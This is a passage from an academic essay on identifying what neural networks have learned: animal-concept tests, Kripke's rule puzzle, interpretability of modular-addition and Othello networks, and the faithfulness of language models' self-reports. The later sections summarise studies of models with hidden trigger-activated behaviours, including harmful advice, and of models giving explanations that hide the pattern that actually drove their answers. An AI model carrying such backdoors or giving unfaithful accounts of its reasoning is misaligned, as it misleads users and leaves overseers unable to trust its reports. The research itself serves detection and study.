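Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, argue that even good transfer can leave out something important, because recognising an X is different from recognising something as an X. A person could learn to sort distributors from other engine parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor does. Some ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, and in their normal surroundings they reliably pick out dead ants. But when researchers dabbed living ants with oleic acid, which decaying ants produce, their nestmates carried them away too. Allen and Hauser would say that the ants recognise dead ants but don't recognise them as dead.

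Allen and Hauser propose that an animal has a concept of death, or something like it, if it represents death separately from the signs of it. Such an animal should be able to use information about a death in quite different situations, and to change its mind about which signs to trust. They designed an experiment for each ability. In the first, researchers play a vervet monkey the recorded distress call of her infant, which has recently died. If she looks towards the loudspeaker as usual, that is no evidence of the concept. If she becomes agitated, she may be surprised or may think that the infant is nearby. The strongest evidence would be no response, because a mother who thought her infant was only missing should search for it. But they admit that this result would also be the hardest to interpret, because she might not have heard the call or might have taken it for another infant's.

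In the second experiment, researchers give an animal a drug that makes it appear dead, and its companions watch it revive. The researchers later drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions still treat both as dead, they probably don't distinguish death from its signs. If they become more cautious in both cases, that is good evidence that they do. The researchers would also have to check that the companions still reacted normally to an animal they had seen killed. Allen and Hauser offered both designs as thought experiments to focus on the methodological problems such tests raise, and added that carrying them out would also involve practical and ethical difficulties.

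An ordinary classifier would fail the second experiment automatically, since its frozen weights can't change in response to a mistake. Engineers could instead retrain it on a few strawberries it had missed and see whether the correction carried over to others. That would test how easily retraining changes the network's concept, but it wouldn't show which concept the network had before.

All these tests work by elimination. Changing the audience ruled out arithmetic as an explanation of Hans's tapping, and new photographs ruled out pure memorisation by the pigeons. The tests leave every rule that fits the results, including rules that no experimenter has considered. A silent network may therefore be harder to check than a cooperative person, but networks are much easier to test than animals. Investigators can run the same network a million times without tiring it or teaching it anything, and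 can try incompatible experiments on identical copies. They can also interfere with its internals. For example, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that switching off one channel helped a maze-running network find the cheese more often.

### What an answer would require

Asking is harder than the second premise suggests, because an answer identifies the learned concept only if the system meets four requirements. It must be able to output language, and it must have words that fit the concept. The part that produces the words must have access to the part that does the task. Finally, the answer must be truthful, meaning it reports what this access provides and not something more convenient.

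A small classifier cannot take a question in words. A network that accepts written instructions can, but it is still hard to check if it cannot answer in words, as experiments with robots show. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In a simulation, the instruction was to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a can of Coke. Both tasks had been in their training data, but in separate collections with different-looking scenes. In another test, they trained a network on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first. It had learned to go by the viewpoint and ignore the words. Someone could ask a person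 who picked up the can what they thought the instruction was, but the networks could not answer that question because they could only move the arm.

Animals mostly fail the first requirement too. A pigeon's peck on the "cat" key works a little like a word, but it gives an answer without the reason for it, as output 949 does. Large language models clearly meet the first requirement, so the other three matter more for them.

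There may be no word for what a network has learned to detect. "Dead" is the wrong word for what the ants detect, and people could find a better one only because chemists had already identified and named oleic acid. A network may group photographs by a texture that nobody has had a reason to name. A language model has a huge vocabulary, but it learned those words from people, who may never have needed to draw the distinction it draws. If it chose the nearest word, its answer would be roughly right but would mislead people in the unusual cases they wanted to know about.

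Access is harder to judge because an answer can sound just as good without it. If engineers attached a language model to the strawberry classifier and gave it only the photographs and the outputs, it could write a plausible account of the classifier's rule, but it would be guessing like any other observer. Even parts of the same system can differ in what they have learned. The CoinRun network had one component that chose the moves and another that estimated how many points would follow. The estimates were highest when the character stood at the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. If the second component had been able to speak, it might have named the wall as the goal, even though the first component sent the character straight through the wall.

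Hans is an unusual case because he could tap out numbers, which were a suitable way to answer sums, but he was not doing arithmetic. People watching took his correct answers as evidence that he had calculated them.

Truthfulness becomes a problem only once a system can speak. A small network can't tell people what they want to hear, and neither can a magpie in a matching experiment. A person, however, may hide an embarrassing reason. Developers fine-tune language models on answers that people have ranked, and people may prefer a sensible explanation to a true one. A language model may therefore fail the third requirement, the fourth or both, and experiments on its self-reports are needed to find out which.

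The shoppers who chose stockings had the words to explain their choice, and nothing suggests that they were lying, but they could not observe how position affected it. The second premise is therefore too strong for anything people do without being able to observe how they do it. It holds best for rules that a person learned in words or worked out deliberately, such as those of long division. If a doctor recognises a serious illness at a glance, asking her how she did it may not work much better than testing her.

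### Questions nobody asks

One objection is that a network's inability to speak matters less than it seems to, because researchers learn only what they think to ask. Suppose the CoinRun network could have answered yes or no. Before anyone moved the coin, a researcher might have asked whether the coin was worth points or whether the character should avoid enemies. Hardly anyone would have asked whether the character would run past a coin to reach the end of the level. A researcher who did think of that question could have answered it without asking the network, by moving the coin and watching.

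This is true of yes-or-no questions, which, like tests, choose between possibilities the questioner already has in mind. But the answer to an open question such as "How do you decide?" can name something the questioner never considered. If the pneumonia classifier had been able to reply that it looked for a metal token, its designers would have had the right hypothesis as well as evidence for it. A search for high regret can also find failures nobody predicted, but it returns a maze where the network does badly, and somebody still has to work out why.

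Open questions also miss things, because speakers mention only what they notice and think relevant. The shoppers, for example, did not mention position. So the objection shows that asking is incomplete, but not that it adds nothing to testing.

### Answers that need interpreting

A deeper objection is that an answer in words fits many rules too. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. After 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008. When his teacher protests, he insists he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understood "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000 and so on". The teacher could rephrase the instruction, but the pupil could interpret the new wording unexpectedly too.

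Saul Kripke turned this into a general puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation that Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

When asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. Kripke's sceptic replies that if the person meant quus by "plus" in the past, they should now say 5. The person might answer that by "plus" they meant counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can then ask what they meant by "counting". The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person determines which operation they meant. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, and many also doubt that Wittgenstein held it.

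If the sceptic is right, asking never eliminates a rule by logic alone, and the second premise is false as it stands. The difficulty applies to people as much as to machines. A network is easier to check in one way, because its weights fix its output for every input. Engineers can run every possible sum through the small network that adds whole numbers from 0 to 112 and see whether it ever behaves like quus. Kripke answered a similar point about calculating machines by arguing that a machine can be faulty, and that its behaviour doesn't determine which of its outputs are mistakes. That is a good objection to treating behaviour as a full account of meaning, but it matters less to investigators who want to know what a network will do and who bring their own standard of what it should do.

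People can communicate despite the puzzle because they tend to continue from the same examples in the same way. Almost nobody who has learned to add 2 writes 1,004 after 1,000, and Wittgenstein thought that such agreement makes explanation possible. Because of it, a person's short answer can eliminate many possible rules. A network's training differs from a person's, so the network may not share these tendencies. Standard image networks classified the cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, where people see a cat. If such a network could report that it went by "shape", investigators would first have to find out what it applied that word to by showing it cats with the skins of other animals.

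## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can read every weight in a trained network and record the output of every neuron for any scan, whereas nobody can examine a radiologist's brain closely enough to see how she reached a diagnosis. But the weights and outputs are thousands or billions of numbers without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these numbers how a network does its task. Its two main tools are probes and interventions.

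### How probes and interventions work

Suppose investigators suspect that the pneumonia classifier recognises hospitals. They run a few thousand scans through the classifier, record the activity of one layer for each scan, and label each record with the hospital the scan came from. They then train a probe to predict the hospital from the record. If the probe succeeds on new scans, the layer contains information about the hospital.

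The diagnosis may still not depend on that information. Hospitals use different machines, so their scans differ in ways that one layer may pass on without any later layer using them. A powerful probe may also work out the hospital for itself from activity that is little more than a scrambled copy of the scan. Researchers therefore try the same probe on an untrained network, where it should do much worse. They also favor linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the recorded numbers and so can read only what the layer already represents in a simple form. When a probe fails, the information may be missing or in a form the probe can't read.

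In an intervention, investigators keep the scan the same, change the part of the network's activity that seems to represent which hospital it came from, and predict the effect on the diagnosis. If they substitute the pattern for a hospital with many pneumonia patients and the probability of pneumonia rises, the diagnosis depends on that pattern. The simplest intervention, an ablation, switches off part of the network. Interventions can mislead too, because the change may disturb other information carried by the same neurons or produce activity unlike anything a real scan would. If the diagnosis doesn't change, another part of the network may be performing the same function.

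Both tools, like yes-or-no questions, require somebody to think of the hospital first. But in at least one network, investigators found a rule that hardly anyone would have thought to ask about.

### A network that adds by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping round to 0 after 112. For example, 40 + 90 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models. It had one layer of attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 neurons. It trained on about 3,800 (30 per cent) of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

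The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the training pairs. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues examined the 128 numbers it uses to represent each input. As the input went from 0 to 112, these numbers rose and fell in regular waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the network's later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency of 14 means 14 complete waves over the 113 inputs. From these waves and the later layers, the researchers reconstructed a procedure in which k is one of the five frequencies and w is 2πk/113.

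1. Represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a point on a circle.
2. Combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. Add up the scores from the five frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

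At frequency 14, each step of one covers 14/113 of a turn. The number 40 lies 560/113 of a turn from the start, which is four full turns and 108/113. The number 90 lies eleven full turns and 17/113 from the start. The leftover parts add up to 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113. The candidate answer 17 lies 238/113 of a turn from the start, which is two full turns and 12/113, so it points in the same direction as the sum. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because full turns don't change the direction.

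One frequency would hardly be enough. At frequency 14, the candidate 25 is only 1/113 of a turn away from the right direction and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate it from 17:

| Frequency | Score of 17 | Score of 18 | Score of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
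| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, with about 2.6 each. In the real network, some frequencies count more than others.

The waves alone only suggested this procedure, so Nanda and colleagues tested it with ablations. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by treating every answer as equally likely.

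The researchers also tracked the rule as it formed. They measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and found that it memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, built the circle mechanism between passes 1,400 and 9,400, and then lost what it had memorised. Its results on held-out sums stayed poor throughout the second period, so an examiner who looked only at answers would have concluded at pass 9,000 that the network had learned nothing except its training pairs, although most of the general rule was in place. The measurement revealed progress that testing would have missed, but the researchers knew which five frequencies to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network.

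### Disagreement about the same weights

Later work has confirmed the circles many times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks trained on this kind of addition arranged the numbers in a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric solution in a network trained to turn pictures of the numbers into a picture of their sum. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the training method and found the same algorithm whenever a network generalised after a delay. The number of neurons effectively used varied from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

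Step 2 has turned out to be more contentious. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different transformer didn't seem to add angles. Instead, it took the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the points halfway between 2 and 4 and between 1 and 5 both lie towards 3, while the point halfway between 7 and 11 lies towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all three halfway points lie on the line through 3 and 9. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the halfway point is on. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around these lines look like slices. They used the name "Clock" for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described.

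The Pizza method has a weakness. For 1 and 7, 2 and 8, or 3 and 9, the halfway point is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line, although the three sums are different. The score for an answer should therefore shrink as the two numbers get further apart on the circle:

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

When the researchers kept one circle at a time, this formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the second transformer's scores, while the Clock formula, which lacks the first factor, accounted for about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of all sums right with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, so the circles compensate for one another's weaknesses. The researchers could not have told the two methods apart from the final answers alone.

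Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and analysed all the neurons of one frequency together. They found that the network adds the two points before those neurons apply their fixed function, as the Pizza algorithm does. They found similar results in hundreds of other networks and concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both types of network carry out a single, more abstract algorithm.

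He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how crude neurons can produce accurate answers. In their simpler networks, each neuron handles one frequency and gives a noisy signal. Neurons that share a frequency have waves shifted by evenly spread amounts, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds them up, much as errors cancel in a majority vote. The random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron handles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that knowing how trained networks add doesn't fully explain why training produces waves at all.

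All these researchers had complete access to small networks doing a task whose rule everyone knows. They agree that the numbers lie on circles and that the outputs peak at the right sum, but they disagree about how to describe the step in between. Even a full record of a network's workings evidently needs interpreting, as an answer in words does. The disagreement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network will add 40 and 90 correctly.

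### Whether it understands addition

On the ability account, the network understands addition modulo 113, and engineers can check the full extent of its competence by running all 12,769 pairs of inputs. It doesn't understand addition in general, because it gives 17 for 40 + 90 and cannot take the number 113 or a different modulus as input.

The network also understands its task on the internal-model account, and the evidence is better than for almost any other network. A few circles replace thousands of separate answers, and the ablations show that the outputs depend on them. Freeborn trained his own version on 60 per cent of the pairs and counts it as a particularly clear case of understanding. He adds that grokking unifies the network's answers. Before grokking, one right answer is no evidence that the next will be right, because the network has stored each separately. Afterwards, the same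 procedure produces all of them, so each right answer is evidence for the others. This holds whether the procedure is the Clock, the Pizza or something more abstract.

If understanding a task requires being able to give reasons, the network does not understand its task. It can't justify its answer that 40 + 90 = 17, or use that answer to work out 17 − 90. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the knowledge is in the network but not available to it. Further training can still reuse some of that knowledge. When Sager and colleagues retrained their networks on subtraction, the networks that used fewer neurons for addition learned subtraction about twice as fast as those that used nearly all of them.

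This would not persuade Searle that the network understands addition, since the man in his room could do the same calculation. So the claim that it understands addition modulo 113 is justified on the first two accounts, but the discovery of the circles gives people who hold the other views no reason to change their minds.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a messier task than addition. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Freeborn recounts that its predicted moves were nearly always legal, even when the researchers had left large parts of the tree of possible games out of the training data.

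The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misread only about 2 per cent of squares, while the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activity until the probe read a different state for one square, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, which memorised games could hardly explain.

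These probes had to be non-linear. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda found that linear probes also worked well if they looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". A disc that stays black counts as "mine" when Black is to move and as "theirs" one move later, so reading "mine" as "black" gives the wrong colour every other turn. The network did keep track of the board, but the investigators had first looked for the distinction that was natural to them rather than the one the network used. If they had tried only linear probes for colour, they might have concluded that it had no accurate record of the board.

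*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. This is compatible with the earlier probes and interventions, which show that the network represents and uses the board, but not that it updates the board by one general rule.

### Accurate routes and orbits without the expected model

The model trained on directions around Manhattan would have passed a simple probe test, even though its implied street map was full of impossible roads. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues report that a probe could read the current intersection from the model's activity about nine times out of ten. They therefore devised a test of whether a model treats a place consistently however it was reached. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same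 destination, the model should allow exactly the same continuations after both. A model trained on shortest routes did so only about one time in ten.

The weakness became visible when the researchers occasionally replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. Replacing about 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds. A model trained on random routes through the city did much better, probably because efficient routes contain few examples of how to recover from a wrong turn.

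Vafa and colleagues studied planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on millions of simulated trajectories, and it predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had been working out positions from forces should have needed few examples. Instead its forces were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, it found formulas that looked nothing like Newton's and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

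This is good evidence that accurate predictions don't imply a model has learned Newton's law. It is weaker evidence about what the model did learn, because the researchers tested what it could easily learn next and did not examine its internals. The original training rewarded only accurate predictions of position, so the model may have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, which need no law of force, or only a patchwork of local rules.

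The same study gives a similar result for Othello. After further training to output whole boards, a network often got the board wrong but produced one with the same legal moves as the real board. It seems to have kept the distinctions that mattered for its task and lost some of the others. Its boards would be good enough for finding legal moves, but not for telling who is winning.

### A ring made of flat pieces

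One of Freeborn's own examples shows that a patchwork of local rules can capture a global property. He took a doughnut-shaped surface and defined a quantity that is zero on the surface, negative inside it and positive outside. A small network with 4,481 adjustable numbers learned to estimate this quantity at any point from its values at 262,144 points in a box around the surface. The training data included no explicit description of a ring or a hole.

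Freeborn then used a standard program to draw the surface on which the network's estimates were zero. The surface consisted of many flat pieces, as expected, but they joined into a single closed surface with one hole. He concludes that the network has a structural understanding of this property. Because the program that drew the surface and counted its holes contributed to this result, he attributes the understanding to the whole pipeline.

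The network's estimate of the underlying quantity is reliable over a more limited range. Far outside the box, the estimate can only continue in straight lines, while the true quantity grows roughly with the square of the distance. This doesn't affect the ring, which lies entirely inside the box. Freeborn also describes a failure on a much simpler task. Gary Marcus trained a network on a few even numbers to return whatever number it received. It succeeded with nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones.

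These examples and his two networks for the orbit of Mars support the claim that understanding can be partial. The useful question about a new network is which properties of its domain it preserves, and within what limits.

### Who decides that a feature means "airplane"

In most networks nobody can write down the rule in advance, so researchers have to name what they find. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions the common assumption that networks must form human concepts to do difficult tasks and that single neurons store them. He accepts that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but thinks the evidence is against individual neurons storing human ones. The adding network supports his doubts, because it adds using waves at frequency 41, which is not how children learn addition.

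A related objection is that a name such as "airplane" is the investigator's interpretation. Someone may choose that name after seeing an airplane in each of the photographs that activate a feature most strongly, but the feature might respond to any long object against a blue sky. Even a good name depends on which inputs people have tested. Beckmann and Queloz mention an "eye" feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. Another feature, "transit infrastructure", responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. If the researchers had tested it only on photographs of railway stations, they would probably have called it "trains".

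The best reply is to treat the name as a hypothesis and test it. If the feature means "airplane", it should respond to an airplane in a hangar but not to a pencil against the sky. Switching it off should make the network worse at recognising airplanes but not birds, and turning it up should make the network report airplanes that aren't there. The investigator still chooses the name but doesn't control the results of these tests, so a wrong name will eventually lead to a wrong prediction.

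This reply answers the objection that names are arbitrary, but it doesn't make them precise. An investigator can use the name "frequency 14" to work out what a perfect wave would do for each of the 113 inputs, but would have to test an "airplane" feature separately on a glider, a kite and a child's drawing to learn whether it responds to them.

Large models also require too many tests. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network that solves one task with one circuit, and they doubted that the approach could scale up without automation. Researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most such features are not single neurons, so the researchers had to train another network to find them, and that network may miss some features or split one into several. When several mechanisms contribute to a task, as they do when Claude adds numbers, an intervention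 can show that one of them affects the output without showing which one produced the answer that a user is worried about.

Looking inside a network can therefore do some of what asking it does, and in the adding network it revealed an answer nobody had suggested. But even if a complete list of the pneumonia classifier's features had included the metal token, somebody would still have had to recognise it among many unnamed patterns.

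## Whether language models report their learned concepts correctly

If the pneumonia classifier had been a language model, its designers could have asked it which signs it used instead of searching its features for the metal token. The answer would have helped only if it was faithful, meaning it matched what produced the diagnoses. To find out how often such answers are faithful, researchers teach a language model a rule, ask it to state the rule, and compare its answer with its behavior.

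### What to compare a report with

Marking a self-report by comparing it with the correct rule can reward the wrong reports. Suppose the designers of the fruit classifier want it to go by "red and speckled", but a language model trained for the job goes by "red". A report of "red and speckled" would get full marks while concealing the shortcut, and a report of "red" would get none, even though the designers need that information.

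The correct answers should therefore play no part in the marking. Instead, someone applies the stated rule to new items and compares the results with the model's own choices on the same items. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, call the percentage of matches the consistency of the report. Right or wrong behaviour can go with a faithful or an unfaithful report:

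| | Faithful report | Unfaithful report |
|---|---|---|
| Right behaviour: goes by "red and speckled" | "I go by red and speckled" | "I go by pointed and leafy" |
| Wrong behaviour: goes by "red" | "I go by red" | "I go by red and speckled" |

The most harmful case is a model that follows the rule "red" but reports "red and speckled", because its designers then have no reason to investigate further.

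As in any other test of a learned concept, the result depends on which items are used. Those two rules give the same answer for 12 of the 16 kinds of fruit, so the false report would have a consistency of 75 per cent if all kinds were equally common. On the other four kinds, which are red without speckles, its consistency would be zero.

### Rules learned from examples in the prompt

The easiest rules to study are those a model learns from labelled examples in its prompt, because its weights don't change and all the evidence for the rule is in the prompt.

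*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested whether models that had learned to sort text by a simple rule could state the rule in their own words. The models already sorted competently, including on unfamiliar kinds of input. GPT-4 stated the rules much more successfully than GPT-3, which failed completely on 7 of the 10 rules in one test, even after the researchers had fine-tuned it on correct explanations. GPT-3 was much like Reber's participants, who sorted strings of letters well but couldn't state the rule. It could write fluent English, so its failures were not due to an inability to produce sentences.

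Loo and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels showing which ones belonged to an unnamed class. GPT-4 then stated the rule and labelled the next few objects, repeating this until it had gone through about 75 objects. The researchers turned each stated rule into a short program and ran it on the objects. For 34 rules that combined an object's own properties, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 15 of the 34 cases. For example, when the true rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 stated "large and blue", which fitted 85 per cent of the labels it had seen.

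The model did worse on 78 rules that could also depend on the other objects shown, such as "the same colour as another object". It never found the true rule for any of these, but its reports apparently described its own behaviour accurately, since 95.5 per cent of its labels in a sample matched the rule it had stated.

The main weakness of this experiment is that GPT-4 wrote its rule before its labels in the same reply, so it could have derived the labels from the rule. Asking for a rule also seems to have changed how it did the task. On the last quarter of the objects, its accuracy with the simpler rules was 98.7 per cent when it wasn't asked for a rule and 93.4 per cent when it was. The 96.3 per cent figure mainly shows that GPT-4 follows a rule it has just stated. Loo and colleagues conclude that the rule and the labels probably come from a common internal representation, and they may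 be right. Finding out which rule GPT-4 uses when it isn't asked to state one would require collecting the labels and the rule in separate conversations.

Even with this limitation, a stated rule can show something that a score doesn't. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's model o3, at its medium setting, solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles when they were given as text, with a number standing for each colour. People who saw the grids as pictures solved 73.0 per cent.

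The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged by hand whether it captured the concept that the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. The numbers were arbitrary codes for colours, so the rule would fail if the colours were numbered differently. Models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did, although their scores were similar. The answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. Asking an open question revealed this shortcut without anyone having to anticipate it, which is the advantage that an open question is supposed to have over a test.

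In those experiments, researchers asked a model to look for a rule. When a model responds to a pattern it wasn't asked to look for, its explanations are much less reliable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong. They justified their choice with arguments about the subject matter and almost never mentioned the pattern, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment didn't mention position when explaining their choices.

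### Rules learned by fine-tuning

A model that has learned a rule by fine-tuning no longer has the examples in its input when someone asks about them, so any correct report has to draw on what training changed in the weights.

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that a language model can correctly report a concept it has learned. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and a place labelled only with a code number. Afterwards the model could often identify the place as Paris, without seeing any of the distances again. In another experiment, a model trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write out the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, especially for complicated structures, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

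In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to prefer the riskier option in questions about money, using examples that never described this preference. When they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it gave answers such as "bold". Models they had trained to write insecure code said their code was insecure. Nobody had trained the models to make such reports, so they could not have been copying answers.

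Asking a model about itself does not reveal every behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied eight versions of the open model Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, usually one that appeared only after a trigger. For example, one answered in French when the prompt contained a particular code word, and another gave harmful advice when the prompt mentioned the sea. When asked general questions about themselves, such models tend to say they are helpful and harmless.

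Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore trained a small add-on for each model. They compared the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning examples with its activity on ordinary prompts, and took the average difference as the pattern that goes with the new behaviour. The add-on learned to keep this pattern active while the model answered general questions about itself, none of which mentioned the behaviour or the trigger. Another term in the training score stopped the model from acting the behaviour out, for instance by answering in French instead of saying in English that it answers in French.

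The researchers asked each model 100 questions and collected five replies to each question. On average across the eight models, at least one of the five replies was correct for 66 per cent of the questions. The figure was 39 per cent for an earlier add-on, which other researchers had trained once on many different models. The new add-on also produced fewer false alarms, but 29 per cent of all its replies still described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. Someone reading a single reply could not easily tell whether the behaviour it described was real.

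One check suggests that the correct replies did more than repeat the fine-tuning data. The researchers saved the French-speaking model at several points in its training. When it had barely begun to respond to the code word, it gave a correct report for at most 8 per cent of questions, although it had already trained on many of the examples. Once it reliably switched to French, it gave a correct report for more than half. A random pattern of the same general shape produced no correct reports.

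The reports could also be broader than the training data. A model fine-tuned only to give false answers to trivia questions described a general tendency to say untrue things, which it had in fact developed. An automatic judge counted 420 of 500 replies as describing this tendency, but independent raters accepted only about 30 per cent of the replies that the judge had put in that category, so the real number is probably much lower.

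### The banned ingredients

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) taught a model a rule, after which it seemed less able to state the rule than before. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The training prompts never mentioned a ban. He then asked the original and fine-tuned models which ingredients they would use for new dishes. The original model avoided all five banned ingredients in 4 per cent of the dishes, and the fine-tuned model in about 90 per cent. But when he asked each model to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, the original model named an average of 0.48 of the five, and the fine-tuned model 0.16.

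A second version learned by reinforcement, earning a higher score for each banned ingredient it left out. It followed the ban equally well but named even fewer of the five ingredients, an average of 0.07. Both versions also became worse at saying what a chef would put in a dish. The original model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93 per cent of dishes, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 14 per cent after reinforcement. Agarwal concludes that training had taught the models to suppress certain words in any context, which would also make it hard for them to name the ingredients they avoid.

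The original model had no ban to report, so the fall from 0.48 to 0.16 is not a loss of knowledge about one. Most dishes also could not score a perfect 5, because few of them traditionally contain all five ingredients. But a model that had learned the ban as a rule about itself should have named more of the five than before, and this one named fewer. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the fine-tuning data did not change this score.

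Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the rule, because its direct answers about which ingredients it would use predicted what appeared in its recipes 87.8 per cent of the time. A predictor based only on how often the model used each ingredient would have scored 77.4 per cent, and the best probe of the model's internal activity scored 83.8. But the recipes in this comparison left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that over 90 per cent of the model's recipes contained none of the five banned ingredients, so the comparison may describe a version of the model that did not follow the ban. The experiment shows quite well that a model can obey a rule without listing it, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew the rule all along.

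### What separates good reports from bad ones

To report a concept correctly, a model needs words for it, access to it and truthfulness, and these experiments suggest where each tends to fail. GPT-4o could easily report its preference for risk because English has a common word for it and the preference affected nearly all the model's choices. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite work by Wang and colleagues that offers an explanation. Fine-tuning of this kind can act like a constant push on the model's internal activity, present both when the model chooses between two investments and when somebody asks what the model is like.

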